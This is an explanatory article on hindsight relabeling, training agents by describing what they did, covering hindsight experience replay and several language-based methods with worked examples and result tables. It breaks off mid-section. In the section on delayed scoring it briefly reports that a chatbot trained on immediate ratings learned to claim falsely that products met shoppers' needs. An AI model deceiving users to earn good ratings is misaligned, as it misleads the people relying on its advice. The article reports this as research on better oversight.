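# Training agents by describing what they did: hindsight relabeling as a form of oversight

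## What does it mean to train an agent by describing what it did?

Hindsight relabeling is a method for training agents on attempts that did not go as instructed. An agent here is a system that takes a sequence of actions to carry out an instruction, such as a robot arm clearing a table or a language model using an online shop. After the attempt, an overseer describes in words what the agent did. This description replaces the original instruction, so the failed attempt becomes a correct example of a different task. The idea grew out of hindsight experience replay, a 2017 technique for agents whose goals are given as states to reach rather than as sentences. Researchers now apply hindsight relabeling to robots and language-model agents.

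The owner of a household robot tells it to "put the mug in the fridge". The robot picks up the mug, carries it across the kitchen and leaves it on the counter. The owner's request is the *instruction*. The *trajectory* is the full record of the attempt, with the robot's camera images and movements in order (papers also call it an execution, a rollout or an episode). The robot chose its movements using its *policy*, usually a neural network, which takes in the current observation and the instruction and gives a probability to each possible next action. Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the network. In reinforcement learning, the adjustment depends on a *reward*, a number that measures how well the attempt went. The simplest reward is 1 if the mug ends up in the fridge and 0 otherwise, so this attempt gets a reward of 0.

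### What an overseer can send back

A reward is only one of the things that an overseer could return for the mug attempt.

| Feedback | For the mug attempt | What the overseer needs | What the agent still has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The movements that would have put the mug in the fridge | The ability to operate the robot | How to do the same in other situations |
| Judgment | "0", "fail" or "worse than the last attempt" | A way to tell better from worse | Which movements were at fault, and what would have worked |
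| Description | "Put the mug on the counter" | The ability to see what happened and put it into words | Which movements the words refer to, and how they bear on other instructions |

*Interactive Learning from Activity Description* (Nguyen, Misra and colleagues, 2021) compares these forms of feedback by who has to do the learning. A demonstration must consist of actions the agent itself can take, so the teacher first has to learn to control the agent. The agent can then learn from relatively few examples. A teacher who gives rewards doesn't need that skill, but the agent needs far more practice. Learning from descriptions takes the agent more effort than learning from demonstrations and less than learning from rewards. The agent has to learn a language along with the task, while the teacher uses one they already speak. The paper rates the teacher's effort for descriptions as "none", but this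 covers only the effort of learning to communicate, not the work of watching an attempt closely enough to describe it correctly.

In *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback*, Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire (2024) illustrate the difference in expertise. Demonstrating a movement for a humanoid robot may take motion-capture equipment, but an untrained person can look at a path through a house and say which instruction it fits.

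A description also does not indicate whether the agent followed its instruction. "Put the mug on the counter" would be the right description whether the owner had asked for the mug to go in the fridge, on the counter or in the dishwasher. In the setting that Misra and colleagues study, the teacher's description depends only on the situation and what the agent did in it, so the teacher does not need to know the instruction.

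### The training loop

Nguyen and colleagues set out the basic procedure, which repeats many times over:

1. **Instruct.** The agent receives a starting situation and an instruction, "put the mug in the fridge".
2. **Act.** The agent makes its attempt, and the system records the trajectory.
3. **Describe.** A describer, who may be a person, a program or another model, looks at the trajectory and writes "put the mug on the counter".
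4. **Store.** The description and the trajectory go into the training data as a pair.
5. **Train.** The system updates the policy so that, given the description as its instruction, it becomes more likely to produce that trajectory.

The last step is imitation, the same supervised training that developers use on demonstrations. The policy gives action a in situation s under instruction d a probability of π(a | s, d). The algorithm of Nguyen and colleagues looks for the policy that maximizes the sum of log π(a | s, d) over every step of every stored trajectory, using the trajectory's description as d. If the robot opened its gripper while holding the mug just above the counter, and the policy gives this action a probability of 0.2 under the instruction "put the mug on the counter", training raises that probability. It does not directly train what the robot does under "put the mug in the fridge".

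In this strict form, the agent never receives a reward or a demonstration, and Nguyen and colleagues use rewards only to evaluate it. Many other systems use descriptions alongside rewards or demonstrations, and some replace the imitation step with reinforcement learning on the relabeled attempts.

In *Spinning Straw into Gold*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a case close to the mug example, from training a language-model agent in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The agent was told to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet, but it took a mug from the coffee machine and put it in the fridge. A second language model read the trajectory and relabeled it "put a mug in a fridge", which turned the failed attempt into a valid example of a different chore.

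Even when the relabeling is sound, the behavior it describes may be inefficient. The agent in that example also visited the microwave, which has nothing to do with putting a mug in a fridge, because it was following a different instruction at the time. Plain imitation would copy this detour along with the rest.

### How a failure can help with the original task

The owner still wants the mug in the fridge, so it isn't enough for the robot to get better at leaving mugs on counters. Relabeling can help because different sentences share words and phrases. The description of the mug attempt links "put" and "mug" to certain movements and objects. If the robot later puts a bowl in the fridge when sent to fetch something else, the description of that attempt links "in the fridge" to opening the door and reaching inside. A policy that has learned both sets of links may be able to put a mug in the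 fridge without ever having seen it done. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an agent that is told "turn right, walk to the kitchen" and ends up in the bedroom. The description "turn right, walk to the bedroom" still teaches it "turn right" and "walk to", and it can learn "kitchen" from a later attempt.

This isn't guaranteed, because a network could treat every sentence as an indivisible label and learn each one separately. *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019) tested this in a controlled experiment. A simulated agent pushed colored objects around to make a given statement about the scene true, and the system relabeled its attempts with statements that were true of the resulting scene. One version of the agent received the statements as ordinary sentences. Another received each sentence as a compressed code that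 had no separate words but kept all the information, so a decoder could restore the sentence without error. On instructions held out from training, the agent given sentences completed 21.5 per episode, compared with 5.8 for the agent given codes.

In a harder version, Jiang and colleagues removed every instruction with the word "red" in its first half from training, then tested the agents on those instructions. The sentence-reading agent completed 8.1 per episode and the agent with the codes 0.8, while random actions achieved 0.2. The sentence-reading agent could therefore follow some new combinations of familiar words, although it completed only about 40 percent as many instructions as it did on those it had trained on. The agent with the codes did poorly even on its training instructions, so part of the gap between the agents comes from weaker learning overall rather than weaker transfer.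 Both agents learned from rewards computed on the relabeled instructions, not by imitation.

More recently, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot arm on "close the microwave", starting from a policy that never succeeded. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, nearly every attempt earned zero reward, so the policy had nothing to learn from and its success rate stayed at zero. Xu and colleagues then had a vision-language model, which takes in video and produces text, describe the failures. The instructions it produced included "pull the microwave door open" and one for putting a mug inside. With these in the training data, success on the original task reached 60 percent by training step 60.

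Xu and colleagues also shuffled the descriptions among groups of attempts, leaving the trajectories and scores unchanged. The success rate of the fully trained policy fell from 94 percent to zero, so the gain depended on the words matching the behavior. They also found that the robot stopped reaching for the mug when told to close the microwave. This suggests that descriptions, besides supplying parts to recombine, help by attaching a stray behavior to the instruction it belongs to. However, the reuse of concepts like "microwave" and "door" is their hypothesis. Their method also does not test descriptions alone, because it keeps the reward for the original task and the vision-language model also scores each attempt against the new instruction.

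The parts also have to appear somewhere in the agent's attempts. If the household robot never goes near the fridge, no description will mention the fridge. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this limit, since a policy that repeats the same uninformative failure gives the describer little useful behavior to describe.

### Descriptions must work as instructions

All of this assumes that a description can serve as an instruction, so descriptions need to use the terms owners use when they ask for things. "The gripper rotated forty degrees and opened above a flat surface" may accurately describe the mug attempt, but no owner will ask for that, and the robot gains little from learning to obey it. The terms must also mean the same thing to the describer and the owner. If the describer calls the freezer "the fridge", the robot will learn to put mugs in the freezer when an owner asks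 for them to go in the fridge.

Nguyen and colleagues state the condition by comparing two probability distributions over the possible descriptions of a trajectory. The first is how likely the describer is to produce each description. The second is how likely each description is to have been the original request, supposing that an ideal agent had carried it out. The closer the two distributions are, the more safely the agent can treat a description as a request it has just fulfilled. Misra and colleagues build the condition into their definition of success. Their agent does well in a round to the extent that the teacher would have described its behavior with the instruction it was given. They call the description a "hindsight instruction", meaning the instruction that would have been correct for what the agent did.

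In practice, developers ask for the description in the form of an instruction. In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (2020), a person looks at a stretch of robot behavior and supplies the instruction for which that behavior would have been optimal. *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2022) uses a hand-written program instead. When a robot told to "reach the green cube" reaches the blue one, the program outputs "reach the blue cube", in the same format as the original instruction.

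When a language model writes the descriptions, the prompt is used to align them with instructions. Xu and colleagues ask for a single imperative instruction of under 20 words, with everyday names for objects, so that an item labeled "akita_black_bowl_1" in the simulator becomes "bowl". Li and colleagues restrict the model further, to six templates such as "put a clean [object] in [receptacle]". Templates keep descriptions and instructions aligned only where someone can list the possible tasks in advance, which Li and colleagues concede may not be possible in open-ended settings.

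### Advice and delayed scoring

Researchers also use "hindsight" for other kinds of feedback, such as advice about what the agent should have done. In the mug example, that advice would be "you should have opened the fridge door". In *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Xi, He and colleagues, a program compares each of the agent's actions with the one an expert would have taken and comments on the difference, as in "You have gone to the wrong direction", followed by "Turn back". Xi and colleagues use "hindsight instructions" for a teacher's remarks on what went wrong, which is nearly the opposite of what Misra and colleagues mean by the term.

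*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) contrasts its method with relabeling. In one example, a shopping agent buys the right shirt in the wrong size. Relabeling would keep the purchase and change the task to buying a shirt in that other size. Koyluoglu keeps the task and uses graded answers and records of the agent's runs to work out what advice would have led to the right purchase. A small separate model then learns to write such advice before the agent acts. This requires someone to know what success at the original task looks like, which a describer does not have to know.

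Hindsight can also be used by delaying the score until the consequences are known. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. A chatbot trained on ratings given right after the conversation learned to claim falsely that products met a customer's requirements, because the customer had not yet found out. Liang and colleagues therefore showed evaluators a simulated outcome, such as whether the purchase met the need, before asking for their rating. Similarly, the owner of a household robot could rate it an hour later, after finding the drink still warm. This rating is better informed than an immediate one, but it is still a judgment, and the trajectory keeps its original instruction.

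"Descriptive feedback" is also an unreliable search term. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it weakly defined and applies it to comments on particular features of behavior or outcomes, such as a comment that a certain joint position is undesirable. Such a comment includes a judgment, unlike the description "put the mug on the counter".

Is describing what an agent did easier and more reliable than demonstrating the task or judging the agent's behavior? What happens to the agent when a description is wrong? A description records what happened but not whether anyone wanted it, so how far can an overseer keep an agent's behavior acceptable by only describing it?

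## How does this grow out of hindsight experience replay?

In hindsight experience replay, the goal is a state to reach, so "put the mug in the fridge" would be a set of coordinates for the mug. If the robot leaves the mug on the counter, the system can look up the mug's coordinates and treat them as the goal instead, without anyone having to watch the attempt or describe it.

In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues built a training method on this substitution. They illustrate it with a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns little from the shot except that it failed, but the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

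Hindsight experience replay (HER) was meant for tasks with *sparse rewards*, where almost every attempt earns the same reward. The usual remedy was a *shaped* reward, which gives partial credit for progress, such as moving the mug closer to the fridge. Writing one takes expertise, and Andrychowicz and colleagues cite a brick-stacking robot whose designers had to balance five terms in its reward.

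### How the method works

An HER agent has a policy and a value function, and both take the goal as an input. The value function, written Q(s, a, g), estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then pursues goal g as well as it can. The reward is −1 for a step that leaves the goal unmet and 0 for a step that meets it. Training repeats five steps:

1. The system picks a goal g and a starting state, and the agent attempts to reach g.
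2. The system splits the trajectory into *transitions*. Each consists of a state, the action the agent took there, the next state, the goal and the reward. The transitions go into a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience that held a million of them in the robot experiments.
3. For each transition, the system picks a substitute goal g′ that the agent reached later in the same trajectory, such as the final position of the mug.
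4. The system recomputes the reward for g′ and stores a second copy of the transition with the new goal and the new reward.
5. The learning algorithm draws random batches from the buffer, in which original and substitute goals are mixed, and updates the networks.

Hindsight experience replay keeps the original goal g in the buffer, so the agent also learns from its failed attempt at g. The training loop of Nguyen and colleagues instead replaces the original instruction with the description.

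The last step involves *off-policy data*, meaning trajectories produced under a different policy or instruction from the one now being trained. The agent moved the mug while trying to reach the fridge, and the algorithm now uses the same movements to teach it about the counter. Q-learning, the family of algorithms that Andrychowicz and colleagues used, can handle this. To improve its estimate for a transition, it computes a target value:

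r + γ · max Q(s′, a′, g)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for slightly less, and the maximum is over the possible next actions a′. This formula does not depend on why the agent chose its action. The goal influenced the choice, but a push that moves a box ten centimeters to the left does so whatever the agent was trying to achieve. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) extended the idea to algorithms that adjust the policy directly.

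### An example with strings of bits

Andrychowicz and colleagues introduce HER with a puzzle. The state is a string of n bits, and an action flips one bit. Each attempt starts with a random string and a random target. The agent has n flips to produce the target, and only an exact match counts. There are 2ⁿ possible targets.

Suppose that n is 4, the string starts as 0000 and the target is 1011. An untrained agent might make these four flips, counting bits from the left:

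| Flip | Before | Bit | After | Reward for target 1011 | Reward for target 0011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | 2 | 0100 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0100 | 3 | 0110 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0110 | 2 | 0010 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0010 | 4 | 0011 | −1 | 0 |

Every flip has the same reward under the original target, so the attempt gives the agent no reason to prefer one flip to another. HER stores the attempt a second time with 0011, the string the agent produced, as the target. Flip 4 now has a reward of 0, and Q-learning can work backward from it. Without discounting, the value of flip 4 becomes 0. The value of flip 3 becomes −1, which is its own reward plus the best value available from the next string. Flip 2 becomes −2 and flip 1 becomes −3.

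In this example, the agent took a detour by switching bit 2 on and then off again. If it reaches 0011 from 0000 in another attempt by flipping bit 3 and then bit 4, the first flip gets a value of −1. This is higher than −3, so the agent will come to prefer the direct route, whereas plain imitation would copy both routes.

Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard form of Q-learning, on strings of different lengths. It solved the puzzle for strings of up to 13 bits (8,192 possible targets) without HER and up to 50 bits (about a quadrillion) with it. Training can have covered only a tiny fraction of those quadrillion targets, so the network must have generalized from the strings it happened to produce to the ones it was asked for.

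The puzzle favors HER because one rule (flip a bit that differs from the target) works for every string. A shaped reward that counts the mismatched bits would also make it easy to solve. Andrychowicz and colleagues chose the puzzle to isolate the problem of sparse rewards, and they also tested HER on harder tasks where a good shaped reward is more difficult to find.

### Pushing, sliding and lifting

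These tasks used a simulated robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. In the first, the arm had to push a box to a target position on a table. In the second, it had to hit a puck so that it slid to a target beyond the arm's reach. In the third, it had to pick up a box and hold it at a target in the air. An attempt succeeded if the object ended up within 7 centimeters of the target, or within 20 centimeters in the sliding task.

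The learning algorithm was DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous movements. On its own, DDPG solved none of the tasks. With a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, it made some progress on sliding only. With HER, it learned all three tasks almost perfectly. Andrychowicz and colleagues then ran the lifting policy on a physical robot, where it succeeded in two of five trials. They retrained it with random errors added to its observations, to mimic a camera's imperfect estimate of the box's position, and it then succeeded in all five.

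Lifting the box needed some help, because an arm that never lifts it gives HER no goals in the air to substitute. At first the team could train lifting only by starting half of the attempts with the box already in the gripper. They later found this unnecessary if some of the targets lay on the table.

HER also helped when the researchers cared about only one goal. In an experiment where the target was the same in every attempt, DDPG did much better with HER than without it, and it learned even faster when the targets varied. Practice at reaching other positions therefore helped the agent reach the one the researchers cared about. Language-based relabeling relies on the same effect.

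Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several shaped rewards that depended on the distance between the object and its target, and none led to success on any task, with or without HER. In some runs the agent learned not to touch the box, probably because a clumsy push in the wrong direction reduced its reward. The researchers tried only fairly simple formulas, and they note that some reward exists that would make each task easy, though it is difficult to find.

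The choice of substitute goals also mattered. The simplest rule, "final", uses the state at the end of the attempt. Three others pick k states at random for each transition:

- "future" picks from the states that came later in the same attempt.
- "episode" picks from the whole attempt, including states that came before the transition.
- "random" picks from everything the agent has encountered in training so far.

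All the rules except "random" solved pushing and lifting almost perfectly, but only "future" came close to perfect on sliding. An action can affect only what happens after it, so a later state from the same attempt is a goal that the action may have helped reach. "Future" worked best with k at 4 or 8. Higher values made performance worse because they left too few transitions with the original goals in the buffer.

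### What the simulator supplies for free

HER depends on two functions. The first, m(s), takes a state and returns a goal that the state satisfies. The second takes a state and any goal g, and returns 1 if the state satisfies the goal and 0 if not. The system needs only this value to compute the reward. In the robot tasks, m returns the object's position, and the second function checks whether that position is close enough to the target.

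The function m serves as the describer. Its descriptions are exact because the simulator tracks the box's position, and they require no human labor. A person could not have described every attempt in the experiments, since a training run involved at least 160,000 of them.

Even these descriptions leave things out. In the pushing task, m returns only the position of the box. If the arm had swept a glass off the table while pushing the box, the relabeled attempt would have counted as the same achievement as a clean push.

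Both functions are much harder to write when the goals are sentences and the agent sees the world through a camera. Xu and colleagues explain that in HER's settings the system can observe the outcome directly and use it as the goal, but with language instructions it has to infer from the robot's behavior which instruction an attempt has satisfied.

### Sentences in place of coordinates

Chan, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *ACTRCE*, were among the first to relabel attempts with sentences. They argued that states make poor goals for an agent that sees through a camera. An agent can walk up to a torch from many directions, and each gives a different image with many details unrelated to the torch. The sentence "go to the torch" covers all of these images and leaves out the unrelated details.

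Chan and colleagues' teacher was a program that read the game's internal state and wrote a sentence about what the agent had reached. If the instruction was "Go to the armor" and the agent walked to the blue torch, the program wrote "Go to blue torch" and the attempt earned a reward of 1 for that goal. The researchers call these sentences "advice", although most describe what the agent did rather than what it should have done.

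They distinguished three types of teacher:

- An *optimistic* teacher describes an attempt only if the agent achieved something it might have been told to do.
- A *knowledgeable* teacher describes whatever the agent achieved, including undesirable outcomes.
- A *discouraging* teacher names a desirable goal that the agent did not achieve, and the attempt is stored with that goal and a reward of 0.

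The discouraging teacher does more than describe what the agent did, because it also tells the agent where it fell short. Chan and colleagues found that the agent needed these negative examples.

They compared the teachers in a grid of tiles, where the agent had to reach a goal tile of a given color and stepping on lava ended the attempt. A DQN without any teacher failed to learn. With an optimistic and a discouraging teacher, the agent's success rate after 32 million frames was 83 percent in a grid with three lava tiles, but only 63 percent in a grid with six. In the harder grid, more attempts ended in lava, and the optimistic teacher did not describe those. When a knowledgeable teacher also supplied sentences like "Reach red lava", success in that grid rose to 80 percent.

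Descriptions of bad outcomes thus helped the agent reach good ones. Chan and colleagues tested this by first training an agent for 5 million frames on descriptions of undesirable outcomes alone. It then learned the desirable goals faster than an agent without this training, presumably because walking to a lava tile takes the same skills as walking to a goal tile. Each result comes from only two training runs. As a side effect, the agent also learns to follow "Reach red lava" as an instruction, which matters for oversight.

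The second test used rooms from the video game *Doom*, which the agent saw in first person. With seven objects in the room, it followed 80 percent of instructions such as "Go to the green torch", compared with 8 percent for a DQN without descriptions. It succeeded 97 percent of the time on instructions that joined two targets with "and", and 83 percent of the time on combinations it had not trained on. An agent that received an arbitrary code for each instruction did as well on single targets but succeeded only 24 percent of the time on pairs.

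Chan and colleagues then tested how many descriptions the agent needed, by silencing the teacher early in training:

| Part of training with descriptions | Success on training instructions | Success on new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 80% | 76% |
| First 10% of frames | 75% | 74% |
| First 1% of frames | 73% | 66% |

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use human describers, but the agent did not learn from those few descriptions alone. After the teacher stopped giving them, the agent could still earn the ordinary reward for reaching the right object. The descriptions probably only had to get the agent to succeed sometimes, and it could then learn the rest from the reward.

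Jiang and colleagues, also in 2019, set out the two functions explicitly for language. Their method assumes that one function supplies true statements about a scene and another checks whether a given statement is true of it. Either could be a person, a program or a trained model. Relabeling was critical in their experiments too, because the agent rarely received rewards without it.

### A describer learned from the agent's own successes

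A program that reads the internal state of a game is not available for most tasks. In *HIGhER*, Cideron, Seurin and colleagues (2019) looked for a describer that needed neither such a program nor a human expert. They noticed that when an attempt succeeds, the instruction correctly describes what the agent did. For example, if the agent earns the reward after being told to "fetch a tiny light blue ball", that instruction can serve as the description of the attempt.

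Their system stores the final state and the instruction from each success, and trains a neural network on these pairs to produce an instruction from a final state. When the agent fails, the network generates an instruction that the final state seems to fit. As in HER, this instruction replaces the original one in a second copy of the attempt.

The describer therefore needs successful attempts to learn from before its descriptions are better than guesses. In a separate test, Cideron and colleagues found that a describer trained on about 1,000 successful attempts was right 20 percent of the time, and one trained on 5,000 was right 70 percent of the time. They acknowledge that HER can work when the agent has never earned a reward, while their method can only make better use of the successes an agent already has. Their method could not have started on Xu and colleagues' microwave task, where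 the robot never succeeded at first. Xu and colleagues avoided the problem by using a model that had learned to describe videos elsewhere.

Cideron and colleagues tested their method in a simulated room with ten objects, which differed in type, color, shade and size. The agent saw only the part of the room in front of it. Each attempt ended when the agent picked up any object, right or wrong, or after 40 steps. In this setting, an untrained agent has a fair chance of occasionally succeeding by luck.

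They first tested how accurate a describer has to be. They took perfect descriptions from a program and replaced each of the four attributes with a wrong one at a fixed probability. At a probability of 50 percent, only about one description in 16 was entirely correct, yet the agent did 80 percent as well as with perfect descriptions. Even at a probability of 80 percent, where almost no description was entirely correct, it did better than a DQN without relabeling.

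Part of the explanation is that a wrong description could still be partly right. At the 50 percent level, descriptions got an average of two out of four attributes right, and the agent needed an average of only 1.7 attributes to tell the target from the other objects in the room. The errors were also random. The program might call a blue ball green in one attempt and red in the next, so no wrong word would recur as consistently as the correct one. The experiment did not test a describer that consistently confused two colors, which would teach the agent the same wrong lesson repeatedly.

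Another reason for caution is that the abstract and the algorithm differ on how rewards are assigned. According to the abstract, the system relabels a failed attempt "with a positive reward". In the algorithm that Cideron and colleagues print, it recomputes the reward for the new instruction using the environment's own reward function. If the experiments followed the algorithm, a false description would have earned a reward of 0, giving the agent some protection against it. The robustness would then come from the describer and reward function together, and would be weaker evidence of how well an agent copes with false descriptions alone.

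In the main experiment, the learned describer began relabeling after 1,000 successes, when it was right about 18 percent of the time. The agent's success rate started to rise at once and soon came close to that of an agent with perfect descriptions, which picked up the correct object about 40 percent of the time early in training. A DQN without relabeling was still near random behavior after 5 million steps, succeeding about 10 percent of the time. By then the describer's accuracy had reached 78 percent.

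The describer and the agent improved each other. Better descriptions led to more successes, and each success gave the describer a new example to learn from. At the beginning, about 90 percent of trajectories were failures, not counting attempts that ran out of time. After 5 million steps, 60 percent were successes and 15 percent were relabeled failures. Cideron and colleagues also tried letting the describer start relabeling before it had seen any successes, or only after 2,000, when it was right about half the time. The agent ended up equally good. They warn that a poorly trained describer might still do harm in other environments, and suggest requiring a minimum accuracy before it starts relabeling.

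A describer of this kind learns only from instructions that the agent has fulfilled, so its sentences keep the form of requests, but it has no examples of sentences about things nobody asks for. In a household, it could learn to report that the robot put a mug on the counter, but it would have no training in reporting that the robot scratched the counter. Cideron and colleagues also mention that their describer cannot produce prohibitions, such as "Do not pick the red ball", or alternatives, such as "Pick the red ball or the blue key".

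HIGhER also uses only the final state, which is enough for fetching an object but not for an instruction such as "walk past the sofa to the kitchen". *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) raises this objection, referring to HIGhER by its earlier name, THER, and proposes writing the new instruction from the whole route.

### From a reward function to descriptions alone

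HIGhER learns the describer and relies on the environment for the reward. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) presents an agent called IMAGINE that does the reverse: it learns the reward and gets its descriptions from a program. The program, acting as a caregiver, watched each attempt and listed every sentence it knew that was true of the final scene. The agent treated these sentences as true examples and the other sentences it had learned so far as false ones. It used both to train a network to judge whether a sentence fits a scene, and this network's output was its only reward.

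The agent succeeded about 95 percent of the time on the goals that the caregiver described, so descriptions can supply the reward function as well as the goals. But the default setup depends on the caregiver listing every true sentence, because any sentence left out is treated as false. Colas and colleagues also tried a less talkative caregiver that gave one true and one false sentence per attempt. The agent still learned, but generalized less well to new sentences.

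Xu and colleagues use their vision-language model for both functions. It scores an attempt 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if the outcome is unclear. HER's simulator computed both results exactly, but the model only estimates them, and it can make the same mistake in both if it misreads the video the same way twice.

Nguyen and colleagues went furthest by training agents on descriptions with no reward function, and Misra and colleagues studied the same kind of feedback mathematically. Training this way removes the need to write or learn a check for every possible goal. But in HER, the recomputed reward confirms that the agent reached the substitute goal and lets it find a shorter route there. An agent that imitates described attempts has neither safeguard, and it learns from a false description just as it does from a true one.

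| Method | Who supplies the new goal | Is a reward function still needed? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HER (Andrychowicz and colleagues) | A formula that reads it from the state | Yes, for every possible goal | The goal may be impossible to express as a formula, and the formula ignores side effects |
| Language HER with a programmed teacher (Chan and colleagues) | A program with access to the game's internal state | Yes | Someone has to write the program for each environment |
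| Language HER with a learned describer (Cideron and colleagues) | A network trained on the agent's successes | Yes | Without early successes there is no describer, and its first descriptions are mostly false |
| Language HER with a learned reward (Colas and colleagues) | A program in the role of a caregiver | Yes, but the agent learns it from descriptions | A true sentence missing from the list counts as false |
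| Description-only learning (Nguyen and colleagues) | A person or model that watches the attempt | No | No reward exposes a false description, and the agent may copy detours |

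## Can descriptions replace rewards and demonstrations altogether?

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether an agent can learn from descriptions alone. Earlier language-based methods also provided rewards or a full list of true sentences, which help the agent learn the language as well as the task. Suppose the instruction is "go to the torch" and the description is "walk up to the light". The agent can infer from a reward of 1 that both sentences fit the same behavior, and from a reward of 0 that they don't. An agent that receives only a single description of each attempt can't make either inference. It can only connect that description with the behavior it describes.

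Nguyen and colleagues call this setting ILIAD, for Interactive Learning from Activity Description. ILIAD does not specify how the agent should choose its attempts or learn from the descriptions. Their algorithm, ADEL (Activity-Description Explorative Learner), learns by imitation, as in the training loop described earlier, and adds a method for choosing attempts.

### Why the choice of attempts matters

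ADEL aims for a policy that responds to each instruction as an ideal agent would. From a given starting point, Bayes' rule relates this policy to the descriptions:

P(trajectory | instruction) ∝ P(trajectory) × P(description | trajectory)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the description here has the same wording as the instruction. The last term is the probability that the describer would use those words for the trajectory. The agent can learn about it by making attempts and reading the descriptions. P(trajectory) is how often an ideal agent would produce the trajectory, averaged over everything people ask for, and the agent has no direct way to learn this.

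For example, a house has one table in the kitchen and another in the hall, and the describer writes "go to the table" for a walk to either. When people ask for "the table", they mean the kitchen table 90 percent of the time, so an ideal agent given only the instruction "go to the table" should go to the kitchen 90 percent of the time. But if half of the training attempts ended at each table, a policy trained by imitation would go to each table half of the time, even though every description was true.

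If the agent's attempts had the right frequencies, it could simply collect descriptions of them and imitate the resulting pairs. Because the frequencies are unknown, ADEL approximates them by drawing attempts from a mixture:

λ × exploration policy + (1 − λ) × current policy

The *exploration policy* ignores the instruction and produces reasonable behavior of any kind. It can be a program or a network trained on trajectories that have no descriptions. For a robot in a house, it might generate paths that avoid walls and don't loop. The current policy follows the instruction as well as it has learned to. The weight λ is between 0 and 1.

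Early in training, the exploration policy provides behavior worth describing. As the current policy improves, its attempts come closer to what people ask for. For example, if most instructions lead to the kitchen, more attempts end there and more descriptions mention it. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method converges to a near-optimal policy under certain assumptions.

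The version they ran uses two networks, one that makes the attempts during training and one that they test at the end. Both learn from each attempt and its description. The network that makes the attempts also learns from a trajectory drawn from the exploration policy, which the system deliberately pairs with the same description even though the two don't match. This keeps the network from relying entirely on the instruction, so its attempts are more varied. In this version, λ is the weight of the mismatched pairs in training. The network they test never learns from those pairs.

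The original algorithm reduces λ toward zero over time, but the main experiments kept it at 0.5. In a side experiment on editing words, reducing λ cut the number of descriptions the agent needed from 608,000 to as few as 368,000, with almost the same final success rate.

### Two tests

In the first test, an agent had to find its way through a building. The data came from *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017), which built a simulator from panoramic photographs of 90 real buildings. The agent sees the view from its current location and either moves to a neighboring location or stops. A typical instruction ends with "Go past the bathroom and stop next to the bed". The agent succeeds if it stops within three meters of the goal. Nguyen and colleagues' exploration policy was a program that picked a random shortest path of two to six steps from the starting point.

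In the second test, the agent had to edit a word according to an instruction such as "replace all n with c". It did this by writing a regular expression, a pattern that specifies which characters to find and what to replace them with. For the word "embolden", the correct pattern was "()(n)()@c", which gives "emboldec". The agent wrote the pattern one character at a time and succeeded if the resulting word was exactly right. The exploration policy picked a valid pattern at random from a large computer-generated set. The instructions in the final evaluation used phrasings that did not occur in training.

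A describer can't always tell from a single edited word which pattern the agent followed. The change from "embolden" to "emboldec" fits both "replace all n with c" and "replace the last letter with c". Either description would be true but vague, and the agent could learn to connect the wrong sentence with its pattern. The system therefore also ran the agent on other words from the dictionary and showed the describer several pairs. If "now" becomes "cow", the agent replaced the n. If it had replaced the last letter, the result would have been "noc".

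Nguyen and colleagues compared ADEL with training from demonstrations and training from rewards. They used DAgger for demonstrations, an imitation method in which the agent acts and the teacher supplies the correct action for every situation the agent reaches. They used REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for rewards, with one reward at the end of each attempt. The reward was either pass or fail, or a graded score for how close the agent came.

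| Feedback | Navigation: test success | Navigation: responses needed | Word editing: test success | Word editing: responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations (DAgger) | 32.0% | 45,000 | 93.0% | 118,000 |
| Descriptions (ADEL) | 31.9% | 406,000 | 89.0% | 573,000 |
| Pass or fail rewards | 20.5% | Target not reached | 0.0% | Target not reached |
| Graded rewards | 11.3% | Target not reached | 0.0% | Target not reached |

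"Responses needed" is the number of demonstrations, descriptions or rewards the teacher gave before the agent reached a target success rate on a separate validation set. The target was 30 percent for navigation and 85 percent for word editing. All figures are averages over five training runs.

ADEL came close to imitation on both tasks. The tie on navigation slightly overstates its performance, because DAgger led on the validation set by 35.6 percent to 32.2. ADEL also needed about nine times as many responses as DAgger on navigation and five times as many on word editing. A demonstration shows the agent the correct actions, but an agent that learns from descriptions has to come across them itself, so it failed more often while learning. Its average success rate during training was between a quarter and a half of DAgger's, which would matter for a physical robot.

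Every method scored low on navigation. In Anderson and colleagues' experiments, an agent that turned in a random direction and took five steps forward succeeded 16.3 percent of the time in unfamiliar buildings. People succeeded 86.4 percent of the time on a separate test set. The agent trained on pass or fail rewards therefore did only slightly better than chance, and the one trained on graded rewards appears to have done worse.

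The comparison with reinforcement learning is less informative than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues mention no exploration policy for the agents trained on rewards. In word editing, those agents never learned to write valid patterns, while ADEL's exploration policy already had a supply of them. The gap between 89 percent and zero therefore reflects both the use of descriptions and the access to valid patterns.

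### Descriptions of aimless behavior

To measure the head start, Nguyen and colleagues varied λ. These are success rates on the validation sets:

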